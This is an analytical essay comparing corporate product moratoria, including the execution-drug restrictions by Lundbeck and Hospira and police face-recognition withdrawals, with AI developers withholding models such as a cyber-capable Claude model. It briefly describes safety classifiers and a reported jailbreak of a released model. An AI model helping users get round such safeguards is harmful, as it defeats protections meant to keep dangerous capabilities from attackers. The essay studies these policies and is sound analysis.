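# What corporate product moratoria teach about AI developers withholding capabilities

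## What withholding a product means

Companies sometimes decline to sell a product that they could lawfully sell, because of what some buyers would do with it. In July 2011 the Danish drug maker Lundbeck decided to keep pentobarbital, a sedative that several American states had begun to use in executions, out of prisons. According to its announcement, reproduced by the Italian anti-death-penalty group Nessuno tocchi Caino (2011), it would supply the drug only through a pharmacy programme that turned away prisons in states carrying out lethal injections. On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic made a comparable decision about Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It kept the model from general release and gave access to about fifty organisations, most of which build or maintain important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the programme,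 explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

Other companies have refused to sell sterile seeds, certain firearms and face recognition. Those cases have run for years, long enough for their results to show, while most of the AI cases are months old. Whether they are a useful guide to the AI cases depends first on what counts as a case.

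A product moratorium is a company's decision, not required by law, to stop selling or not to start selling a product it could sell, either temporarily or indefinitely. The company may withhold the product from some buyers and uses while still serving others, as Lundbeck and Anthropic did. Lundbeck kept its drug on the market because patients needed it, The Hindu reported, and Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software.

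A legal ban differs from a moratorium, even when both cover nearly the same goods at nearly the same time. *Danish firm Lundbeck to stop US jails using drug for lethal injections* (Gabbatt and Batty, 2011) notes that the British government had banned the export of pentobarbital to the United States before Lundbeck acted. A British exporter that obeyed the ban was not choosing to withhold the drug. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, and chose to block certain uses of it. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US government ordered the company to limit access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, to US nationals. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, but this was not a moratorium because it did so to comply with the order.

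Withholding a product differs from recalling it, cancelling it for commercial reasons, or not having finished it. A recall takes back goods already on the market because they have a defect. Lundbeck's sedative had no defect, and Anthropic worried about Mythos Preview because it worked so well. A commercial cancellation happens when a company drops a product because it isn't profitable, and an unfinished product is one the company is still fixing. In AI, these last two are hard to tell apart from restraint because a developer can attribute almost any model's delay to caution.

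Anthropic's April decision was also voluntary in that the company's own written policy did not require it, according to the *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Mythos Preview. That policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, governs how Anthropic assesses the risks of its models.

### What an AI developer can hold back

A model such as Claude consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn a request into an answer. The developer sets the weights by training the model. In pretraining, the long first stage, it runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. It then adjusts them further to produce a useful assistant. Training and running a model both require compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Most customers never receive the weights. They send requests to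 computers run by the developer or a cloud company and get answers back. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on.

Withholding, in the AI sense, is a developer's choice not to train, use, release or open up a model or ability that it has or could build. It can happen at five points:

- A developer can put off training. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached) by at least six weeks, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported.
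- It can train a model and keep its own staff from using it. In February 2026 Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview through a 24-hour review before allowing widespread internal use.
- It can use a model internally and not release it to the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and as other developers have done with voice-cloning models.
- It can sell access and keep the weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do this with their leading models, and in July 2026 Anthropic alone of the three declined to sign an industry letter in a dispute over open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).
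- It can release a model and block particular uses. Since its launch in June 2026, Fable 5 has passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described.

Developers block uses in two main ways. Refusal training adjusts a model's weights so that it declines certain requests but still answers others. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and stops the ones it scores as harmful. Fable 5 relies on classifiers. *Behold Mythos!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described it as identical to Mythos 5 except for what it will not answer. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, so some legitimate scientific and security work also goes to the weaker model.

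A contract can also restrict how a product is used, without any software. Bioscience Technology's *Danes restrict use of death penalty drug* (2011) reported that Lundbeck approved each order and made buyers sign a promise not to resell the drug to prisons. Anthropic tried something similar with the US military, insisting on terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No*.

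The earlier in the process a developer stops, the less it has to guard afterwards. If it never trains the model, there are no weights to steal. Once the weights exist, the developer has to protect them from theft, and once the public can send requests, it also has to rely on its safeguards holding up against every user who tries to get round them. Albergotti wrote that no AI model has ever avoided a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that the safeguards fail. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the government acted on a report of one. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

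### A test for restraint

Two questions help to separate restraint from ordinary business. Could the company have sold the product? Did holding it back cost the company anything?

Mythos Preview meets the first criterion. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) shows that Amazon's cloud division was already offering it to approved customers on the day of the announcement. Anthropic had also set a price of $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) that a customer sends in and $125 per million that the model produces. The cost of withholding is harder to estimate. Anthropic gave up general sales of unknown size and promised its partners up to $100 million in free usage. That figure is the retail value of the usage, whereas the expense to Anthropic was the cost of the compute plus whatever the same chips could have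 earned from paying customers.

A company can withhold a model it never meant to sell. A better test than its original intention is whether a seller who did not care about the harm would have put the model on the market. Anthropic, for example, saves snapshots of a model during training and does not sell them. This is not restraint, because a better version is on its way and even an indifferent seller would wait for it. Anthropic also keeps a version without any safeguards, which it calls "helpful only", for use in testing. That version was never meant to be a product either, but an indifferent seller might well sell it, since some people would plausibly pay for a powerful model that never refuses.

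Mythos Preview is a hard case because of its running costs. In March 2026, before the announcement, a misconfigured website exposed Anthropic's draft launch post. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the draft described the model as a serious cybersecurity risk, expensive to run, and not yet ready for general release. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quoted the company's plan to make it "much more efficient before any general release." Fable 5 arrived nine weeks after the April announcement. *Behold Mythos!* gives its price as $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% below that of Mythos Preview. The lower price is consistent with some of the wait being for engineering work, though a company can also cut a price for other reasons.

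Expense does not explain everything, however. A company whose only problem is a costly product can charge a high price and let customers decide. Anthropic set a high price but also limited its partners to cybersecurity work, which turns away paying customers for no commercial reason obvious from outside. Anthropic probably showed some restraint, but less than nine weeks of it. The exact length depends on when Anthropic would have released the model had it not been worried, and outsiders know only when it did release it.

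The same uncertainty applies to the training delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security projects. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, and one reader commented below it to ask whether Anthropic had merely finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. If so, the delay fails the first question. On the second, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading, less than two weeks after the company's stock-market debut, is weak evidence that the delay cost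 Anthropic nothing, though it does show that investors did not punish the company for it.

### The dispute over motives

Some critics think that withholding is mostly good business. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, spoke of "fear-based marketing" and compared the Mythos launch to building a bomb and then offering to sell people a shelter for $100 million, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. But the $100 million was usage credits that Anthropic offered partners for free, and partners pay only after the credits run out. Altman also granted that some of the safety concerns were real. Marcus noted in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic called the model too dangerous to release, its valuation then rose sharply, and two months later the company added guardrails and put the model on sale. Fortune's *Anthropic releases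 its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that the release came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock-market listing.

Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. The timing of the June release looks bad, but a release with new safeguards is consistent with that plan, whether or not the safeguards are adequate.

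Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* describes how AI companies spend billions on a leading model, only for competitors to copy much of its ability by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and release cheap open-weight substitutes. A restricted release gives fewer users the chance to distil the model, which protects the price of whatever the company releases next. Even Reason's largely favourable article called the group of Mythos partners a cartel, though it still found it notable that a large AI company had declined to ship something. The software developer Simon Willison, however, thought that the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026), and Stratechery, despite its suspicion of the company, could accept that the cautious rollout was justified.

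Amodei does not really deny that restraint can benefit a company commercially. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But in the same essay he set out his "Race to the Top" theory, in which responsible practices such as restraint are supposed to win recruits and customers, and competitors copy them for that reason.

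Mixed motives do not determine whether a restraint has any effect. The drug makers also had mixed motives. Reprieve's *Helping pharmaceutical companies stop their medicines being used to kill* reports that they often acted after close consultation with their investors, but the investors' involvement does not make it easier for a prison to buy a sedative. Motive matters more for how long a restraint will last. A company that withholds a product to protect its reputation has a reason to continue only while people are paying attention.

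### Keeping a restraint and making a product scarce

In a 2011 statement quoted by the Death Penalty Information Center, Lundbeck's chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, said the company had never sold pentobarbital directly to prisons and so could give no guarantees. He expected only that its new programme would play a substantial role in restricting access. Lundbeck could control its own conduct but not the supply of pentobarbital to prisons. A company may withhold a product for years while the buyers it refuses get the same thing elsewhere, though people often treat a company's restraint and those buyers' lack of access as one outcome.

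That had just happened with another drug. Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, opposed its use in executions and stopped making it altogether. Ohio, Texas and several other states switched to pentobarbital, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. Reprieve, which campaigns for such restrictions and so has an interest in their success, says later controls by more than a dozen manufacturers made it impossible for states to buy the traditional execution drugs. Even then, only some states stopped executing people, while others turned to new mixtures of drugs whose makers had not yet restricted them.

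The restraint on Mythos lasted only nine weeks, but it may still have done some good. Before Fable 5 went on sale, the first fifty or so partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This could have given defenders a head start, if that was the aim, but how much it helped depends on how many of those flaws were repaired before attackers had a comparable tool. The number of flaws found doesn't show this.

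Anyone who reasons from the drug makers to the AI developers relies on an argument with three premises:

1. A given force made past moratoria hold or fail.
2. That force is present in AI, or absent from it.
3. Nothing peculiar to AI outweighs it.

If all three are true, withholding in AI should tend to turn out as it did in the earlier cases. "Hold or fail" has to refer to the same outcome throughout, either whether the company kept its word or whether the product became scarce, because the two can have different causes. Concern for its reputation may lead a company to keep a promise without affecting what its competitors do.

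The first premise is a claim about causes, and the few cases that bear on it are messy. Lundbeck was the only licensed American supplier of injectable pentobarbital, and it acted after a British export ban, so its success alone doesn't show which circumstance mattered. The second premise is about present facts, which in AI can change within months. Most objections to the comparison are objections to the third premise. A sedative has to be made in a factory, but copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. A single model also has thousands of uses, while a drug has only a handful.

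It takes more care to draw a lesson from a condition that is absent than from one that is present. Suppose drug makers succeeded in withholding a drug because very few firms made it, but many firms can build a capable model. AI developers then lack that advantage. To conclude that their restraint will fail, we would also have to show that nothing else could make it succeed.

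## What changes when one supplier refuses to sell

When a company stops selling a product, some of its customers go without and the rest buy from other suppliers. The substitution rate is the share of the company's sales that those suppliers take over.

Economists have studied this kind of replacement mostly in fossil fuels, where they call it leakage. When an oil field closes, the price of oil rises slightly, and producers elsewhere start pumping from wells that would have lost money at the old price. *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much closing high-emission fields would cut global emissions, accounting for the extra production elsewhere and how polluting it is. A report from the Ivey Energy Centre in Canada cautions that nobody can observe leakage directly, because measuring it means comparing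 what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

### The arithmetic

The same reasoning works for any refusal to sell. Let s be the company's share of a particular use before it withdraws. Let r be the substitution rate, and let q measure how well the replacement works compared with the original, so that q = 1 means equally well and q = 0.5 means half as well. The withdrawal takes away s. Competitors put back a fraction r of it, and each unit they put back is worth q of the old ones. As a share of the original total, the use falls by

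s − (s × r × q) = s(1 − rq)

Suppose a company that supplies 60% of the product for a particular use stops selling it, and competitors replace 80% of its sales with a product that is just as good. The use falls by 0.6 × (1 − 0.8), or 12%. If the replacement works only half as well, the reduction is 0.6 × (1 − 0.4), or 36%, three times as large. For oil, central estimates of the net saving are roughly 40 to 50% of the emissions from each barrel left in the ground, which corresponds to an rq (the share replaced times the replacement's relative quality) of 0.5 to 0.6.

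The product rq can also exceed 1, and then the refusal makes matters worse. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) describes bans that had this effect. Bitcoin's software fixes the number of new coins, so when some miners shut down, the rest produce those coins instead. Measured in coins, r is therefore 1, and the effect on emissions depends entirely on how dirty the remaining miners' electricity is.

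The value of q depends on what it measures, so whoever calculates it has to choose the harm first. Because a less accurate face recognition system finds fewer suspects, q is below 1 for a police force. But the same system may pick out more innocent people, which would put q above 1 for anyone worried about wrongful arrests.

The formula also applies only once the market has adjusted, which takes time. If competitors take L months to arrive and then replace all of the company's sales, the refusal prevents L months of those sales. That equals L months of total use only if the company was the sole supplier. With a 60% share and a six-month gap, the refusal prevents 3.6 months of total use. If competitors replace only 80% of the sales after those six months, the 12% reduction continues, and the total over two years is 3.6 + (0.12 × 18), or about 5.8 months of use out of 24. A company that resumes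 selling before competitors arrive prevents only as many months of its own sales as its refusal lasted. Some of that use may also be delayed rather than prevented, since a detective can keep a photograph and search for the face a year later.

### What makes substitution easy or hard

Spare capacity raises r and shortens L. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) ranks goods by how easily trade in them can be rerouted after a government cuts it off, and crude oil is among the easiest. Russian output stayed within about 0.2 million barrels a day of its level before the invasion of Ukraine. Gas is harder, because Europe could switch to liquefied gas only as fast as its terminals and pipelines allowed. Specialised inputs such as neon and palladium are the hardest to replace in the short run. Governments caused these interruptions, but a buyer faces much the same problem finding a new seller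 when a company refuses to sell.

A refused buyer may even get the original product through a middleman. About 90% of Iran's crude exports reach China through ship-to-ship transfers and relabelling as Malaysian oil, according to the same paper. China's recorded imports from Malaysia rose from about 0.2 million barrels a day in 2019 to 1.1 million in 2023, which is more than Malaysia produces. Sales through a middleman count towards r just as a competitor's sales do, which is why Lundbeck made its buyers promise not to resell.

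The cost of entry determines whether new suppliers appear and how long they take, so it affects L first and r later. When a product must be made in a licensed factory, as the execution drugs were, r can stay low for years. The quality gap between the withdrawn product and the next best one determines q.

A company's substitution rate also depends on who else is refusing. Suppose two companies each supply 40% of a market and several small ones share the remaining 20%. If one of the two stops selling, the other can probably pick up most of its customers. If both stop, the small companies have to expand fivefold to fill the gap. The effect of both refusing together would therefore be larger than the sum of the effects of each refusing alone.

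### Three companies and the police

Three large technology companies restricted their sales of face recognition within four days in June 2020, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The restrictions differed considerably in scope.

IBM was the first to stop selling. On 8 June 2020, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress in a letter that the company no longer offered "general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (IBM, 2020). The withdrawal applied to every customer, and Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called it the boldest move yet by a big technology company against discriminatory uses. But the phrase "general purpose" would still allow IBM to build a system for a single client, and IBM would continue to support its existing customers, according to ASIS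 International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

Amazon followed on the Wednesday, stopping police use of Rekognition, a service it had been selling for nearly four years (Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*). The moratorium was for one year, which Amazon hoped would give Congress time to write rules. It exempted organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children, including Thorn and Marinus Analytics, according to the company statement quoted in Input's *Amazon has placed a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. On 18 May 2021, with no federal rules in place, Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely (ACLU of Washington, 2021).

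In a 2020 interview, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell facial recognition technology to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, 2020). The promise did not cover police abroad. Smith acknowledged in the same interview that Microsoft was not selling the technology to American police departments at the time (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020).

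None of these commitments has an end date. IBM described its product as discontinued, Amazon's extension is indefinite, and Microsoft's promise lasts until there is a national law. Read literally, and in the absence of such a law, all three would still apply in 2025 and 2026. However, the announcements provided for no outside checks, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is keeping its promise or has quietly dropped it.

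### Who kept selling

Clearview AI, a small New York company, kept selling its software, which compares a photograph with billions of faces that the company copied from social media without permission. Tuccille (2021) wrote that the company attracted police forces with free trials, and that more agencies had used the software than was previously known, in some cases without authorisation.

By February 2022 Clearview was advertising 3,100 customers, many of them still on trials, according to The Star's *Facial recognition company Clearview AI seeks first big deals, discloses research chief* (2022). BBC's *Clearview AI used nearly 1m times by US police* reported the following year that Clearview's founder claimed nearly a million searches for American police and a database of 30 billion images, but that police had not confirmed the number of searches. In 2024 The Record's *Law enforcement searches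 of Clearview AI facial recognition doubled in past year* reported that the company now claimed 2 million searches and 50 billion images. The 2023 search figure was a running total, but the 2024 figure could be either a running total or a single year's searches, so the two suggest growth without giving a reliable rate.

Even so, Clearview remained a small business. In early 2025 it had $16 million in annual recurring revenue, made no profit, and had struggled for four years to win federal customers, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs*. It has since had more success with them. BISI's *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security* lists a $10 million deal with the immigration agency ICE in 2025 and a $225,000 contract with the border agency in February 2026. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at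 BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was also using it and wanted six accounts for missing-person investigations.

Police could also turn to lesser-known specialist vendors. Hundreds of police agencies around the world use a system from the Japanese company NEC, according to Edmonton Police Service's *Facial Recognition*. The Edmonton force runs it against its own and Calgary's mugshots, a far narrower search than Clearview's. Three forces in Ontario use Idemia, and the Virginia State Police had a DataWorks Plus system that used Rank One's algorithms. Government agencies are also becoming suppliers. ICE wants to give its own face recognition tool to thousands of local officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026).

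A law can constrain Clearview in a way that Amazon's restraint cannot. Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview and ordered it to delete data, and in October 2026 the company was arguing that the deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). In the formula, an enforceable order lowers r, but when one company refuses to sell, its competitors still determine r.

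### What happened to police use

Records of face recognition use from before June 2020 are poor. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the federal firearms bureau had used outside face recognition systems between April 2018 and March 2020 but had no way to track which ones its staff used (GAO 2021). Twenty federal agencies with law enforcement officers owned or used the technology. Six ran it on images from the protests and unrest of 2020, which had prompted the three companies to act.

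Police use of facial recognition seems to have expanded afterwards, at least among larger forces. The companion report, GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology*, found that ten federal agencies planned to expand their use, mostly with new systems, though some federal use is for logging in to devices rather than for policing. The Major Cities Chiefs Association (2021), which represents big-city police chiefs, began writing a guide in spring 2021 and referred to more agencies launching programmes.

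Smaller departments look quite different. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that only 3 of the 154 local and campus forces that gave usable answers had used face recognition in 2023 or 2024. Of the 132 that had never looked into it, about half cited a lack of money and 57 had never thought of it. The survey didn't list the lack of a willing seller as a possible reason, but only 11 answers fell under "other." The state police had a system until March 2024 but reported no searches with it from 2022 onwards. CLOSUP's *Likelihood of using facial recognition technology* reports that in a spring 2024 University of Michigan survey, 3% of Michigan local governments said their police already used the technology and 44% didn't know.

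Clearview's growth after Amazon's withdrawal doesn't show that r was close to 1. Microsoft had no sales to American police departments, so its promise could not have reduced their existing use. Amazon's and IBM's shares are unknown. If the three companies together had supplied 5% of police searches, their withdrawal could have cut the total by at most 5%, and ordinary growth would have hidden the drop within months. Clearview might well have grown just as fast with Amazon still in the market, since Amazon had no comparable collection of scraped faces to offer. To estimate r, a researcher would need a list of the agencies that used Rekognition in June 2020 and a record of what each was using a year later.

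Brad Smith worried that less responsible companies would replace those that stopped selling, and that their products would do more harm per use. *Black Lives Matter could change facial recognition forever*, in The Nation Thailand, quotes an interview in which he said that if responsible companies were to "cede this market to those that are not prepared to take a stand," the result might not serve Black Americans. The claim about harm per use is plausible for Clearview, given where its images come from, and less so for a vendor whose system searches only mugshots. Companies that would rather keep selling also have an interest in making this claim.

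### Axon's return

Axon makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. In 2019 its outside ethics board concluded that face recognition wasn't reliable enough for body cameras and worked unequally across races and genders. The board asked Axon not to proceed with face-matching products, and the company agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*.

In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, published on 2 December 2025, Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith (2025), announced a field test with the police in Edmonton, Canada. He also disclosed that the company had continued laboratory research throughout. A company can do research without developing a product, but anyone who took the 2019 promise to mean that the work would stop was mistaken.

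The test began the next day with up to 50 officers. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) called it the first trial of Axon's face recognition cameras by any police service. The cameras checked faces against a watch list of "high-risk offenders" whenever an officer was recording, and trained officers reviewed possible matches later. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported in April 2026 that the province's privacy commissioner had warned that the police didn't have approval. Rick Smith had insisted that the test was not a launch. Axon (2026) presented its next camera in October 2026 and promised 25 times the processing power for present and future AI features, but it didn't announce face recognition as one of them.

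Axon's refusal may have achieved more than those of the three bigger companies because its market had fewer sellers. UNB reported that Axon's rival Motorola Solutions says it could also switch on face recognition in its cameras but has chosen not to use it for proactive identification for now. With both companies withholding the feature, a police force that wanted it had few other sellers to turn to. The algorithm was never scarce. Axon got the one for Edmonton from Corsight, a specialist vendor that already supplied police in Essex. If there was a chokepoint (a stage of supply controlled by so few companies that their refusal greatly reduces supply), it was the camera. This is an inference from the structure of the market, and nobody has measured how many forces would have bought such cameras in 2020.

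Rick Smith's reasons for coming back are partly about substitution. He argued that the technology had become more accurate and the rules clearer, but also that police around the world were already using it and that Axon, if anyone, should be exploring it. A company can argue for ending its restraint if it believes that r is high and that its own product would be safer than its competitors'. Competitors who never stopped selling are evidence that r is high.

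### Signals to legislators and competitors

The formula counts sales, but a critic can reply that the companies were trying to bring about legislation. IBM wrote to Congress, Amazon wanted to give Congress a year to act, and Microsoft made its promise conditional on a law. The Next Web ran the headline *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020), and New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* used the announcements to press Congress and state legislatures for a prohibition. Three withdrawals in four days also look like companies copying one another.

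This objection is serious, especially where s is small. Suppose a company with 2% of a market withdraws, and the substitution rate is 80%. Use falls by 0.4%. If the withdrawal also adds two percentage points to the chance of a law that would halve use, the expected reduction from the law is 1%, more than twice the reduction from lost sales.

But the two percentage points are invented, and the evidence from 2020 for an effect of that kind is thin. IBM's letter thanked lawmakers for a police reform bill they had already introduced. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use* describes the bill's limits, which would have included a ban on face recognition on federal officers' body cameras. The idea of a legal limit therefore came before the companies' restraint, and the bill never became law. The companies may have influenced one another,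 but they were all responding to the same protests and might have acted anyway. In Virginia, a 2022 act authorised local police to use the technology from January 2023 if they adopted a written policy.

A company's refusal to sell can also make a legal ban less likely. A legislator may conclude that the companies have dealt with the problem, or a company may give up a few sales and gain a say in the rules. Microsoft had been asking for regulation since 2018, but in state legislatures it argued for rules and against a legal moratorium, according to The Nation Thailand. One way to test whether refusals help or hinder a ban is to compare those who act first with those who follow. *Understanding supply-side climate policies* does this for countries that restrict fossil fuel production, and also considers the campaign groups that demand the restrictions and help make them last. For companies,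 useful evidence would be a legislator who changed position because of a refusal, or a competitor that withdrew without facing the same public pressure.

### What to estimate for AI

For an AI developer, s is its share of the harmful use, which can be very different from its share of the AI market. A developer whose model is the first to have some dangerous ability has a share of 1 for that ability, however small the company is. Anthropic may have been close to a share of 1 with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

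When s is near 1, the effect depends mostly on L. For AI, L is the time between an ability's first appearance in a restricted model and its availability elsewhere without those restrictions. Researchers can estimate this lead time from the lags between successive models. The effect also depends on how long the restraint lasts. Anthropic released a version of Mythos with safeguards after nine weeks, so from then on any further benefit depended on the safeguards.

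The substitution rate, r, depends on whether other developers with an equivalent model are willing to serve the refused users. One open-weight model may be enough to bring r close to 1, since no supplier has to expand its capacity. The remaining limits are the cost of running the model and the users' skill.

Estimating q requires testing substitutes on the harmful task itself, because a substitute that scores slightly lower on general benchmarks may be just as good at finding an exploitable software flaw, or may be unable to find one. If a developer justifies its restraint by the laws it hopes to encourage, the change in the chance of such a law needs a separate estimate, based on evidence from legislatures rather than sales.

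## Why drug makers could restrict executions

When three technology companies restricted their sales of face recognition in 2020, police could still buy it elsewhere. American prisons had more trouble getting execution drugs in 2011, when the makers of two of them stopped supplying prisons within six months. Lethal injection, the main American method of execution, traditionally uses three drugs: an anaesthetic to make the prisoner unconscious, a paralytic, and potassium chloride to stop the heart. For about three decades the anaesthetic was sodium thiopental. Hospira was its only American maker, and 34 of the 35 states that executed by injection used it, according to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011).

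### Two drugs in one year

The thiopental shortage began as an ordinary supply problem. Hospira's supplier stopped making the active ingredient, and Hospira planned to resume production at a plant near Milan (Scientific American, *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*). Italy then demanded that Hospira control the drug all the way to its final user, so that none was used in executions. On 21 January 2011, Hospira announced that it was leaving the thiopental market, in a statement reproduced by the Texas Death Penalty Blog (2011).

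Hospira's exit from sodium thiopental barely counts as a moratorium. Italy would not allow exports without a guarantee that the drug would not be used in executions, the company had no American plant that could make it, and it feared that Italian authorities would hold it liable for any vial that ended up in a prison. Its exit cut off hospitals as well as prisons. Hands Off Cain's *Excellent Decision by Hospira to Cease Production of Sodium Thiopental* (2011) shows that even this campaign group had asked for less and would have accepted sales contracts that limited the drug to medical use and kept it out of prisons.

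States first looked for thiopental abroad. Six bought it from Dream Pharma, a British supplier, until Britain banned such sales. The ACLU's *Uncle Sam's Drug-Seeking Behavior* described the company as essentially an office above a travel agent in West London. Nebraska got some from India. In March 2012 a federal judge blocked further imports, ruling that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had ignored the law by letting the drug in, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Texas and Arizona tried an Indian source again in 2015, and the FDA stopped the shipments, according to Death Penalty News (2016). American drug law, which is meant to keep medicines safe, thus kept out foreign supplies of an execution drug.

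The states' other option was to use a different anaesthetic. Oklahoma switched to pentobarbital in 2010, and by the spring of 2012 twelve states had executed 47 people with it. Scientific American reported that Lundbeck, the sole licensed supplier, at first said it had no legal control over what buyers did with the drug. The company wrote to governors and prison departments in 16 states asking them not to use pentobarbital in executions, but they ignored the request.

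In July 2011, Lundbeck announced a programme that relied on changing how it distributed the drug instead of on persuasion. It had been selling through several distributors. Now it shipped through only one, Cardinal Health, directly to hospitals and treatment centres, so that its order checks and no-resale promises covered every buyer. No new American law had given Lundbeck the power to do this. Its earlier position that it couldn't control the drug's use was accurate under the old system, in which it couldn't see the final buyer, but it was free to replace that system and did so within months. When a supplier says it can't control how its product is used, that may be true only of the way it currently sells the product.

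Lundbeck didn't withdraw Nembutal, its brand of pentobarbital, completely. It cited a survey of more than 200 American doctors and pharmacists, 90 per cent of whom said that losing the drug would compromise the emergency treatment of some convulsions (PharmaTimes, *Lundbeck moves to stop use of Nembutal for executions in USA*). In December 2011 Lundbeck sold the rights to Akorn, an Illinois company, which signed an agreement not to sell the drug for executions. The agreement kept the restriction in place under the new owner, which a statement of principle from Lundbeck's chief executive might not have done.

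### Pfizer and the end of open sales

Other makers added controls over the next few years, some under pressure from investors. Mylan made a paralytic used in some executions, and in 2014 the investment firm DJE Kapital sold $70 million of Mylan shares because it expected its own clients to object (Death Penalty News, 2015). Missouri gave up a plan to use the anaesthetic propofol after the drug's maker warned that European export controls could cut off the whole country's supply if the state went ahead, according to The Medicine & Justice Project's newsletter.

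In May 2016 Pfizer banned the use of its products in executions, closing what the New York Times called the last open-market source of the drugs. But The Intercept's *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* (2016) pointed out that Pfizer itself had never been a known supplier to prisons. Its connection to executions came through Hospira, a company it bought in 2015 that made several drugs states had used or intended to use. States were already getting drugs in secret when Pfizer announced the ban. There were 28 executions in 2015, 20 in 2016 and 23 in 2017, so most of the decline came before the policy.

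### Ways round the refusals

States had bought pentobarbital before Lundbeck's restrictions took effect. In the spring of 2012, Texas still had enough for the seven executions it had scheduled that year, and Oklahoma had enough for three more. The drug expires after about 18 months, so these stocks could not last indefinitely, but they help explain why there were as many executions in 2012 as in 2011.

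Compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order, became a more lasting source. *The Supply-Side Attack on Lethal Injection and the Rise of Execution Secrecy* (Fan, 2015) explains that they operate under state licences and outside the FDA's approval system. A state that used one no longer had to find a manufacturer with a federally approved product. Pentobarbital itself had never been scarce (vets use it to put animals down), and Lundbeck had controlled only the finished, approved vials. But the compounded drug was less reliable. In March 2015 Georgia called off the execution of Kelly Gissendaner at the last minute because its pentobarbital looked cloudy.

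Georgia law treats the name of the pharmacy that made that batch as a state secret. Route Fifty (2017) reported that Arizona, Arkansas, Missouri, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and several other states also concealed how they got their drugs. Sarat, Dassin and Orr (2023) found that these secrecy laws break with America's long history of openness about who carries out executions. The laws also weaken the pressure that had worked on Lundbeck and Mylan, because an unnamed supplier doesn't risk its reputation by selling the drugs. In 2026, Kentucky and Idaho also passed laws shielding their execution procedures from scrutiny.

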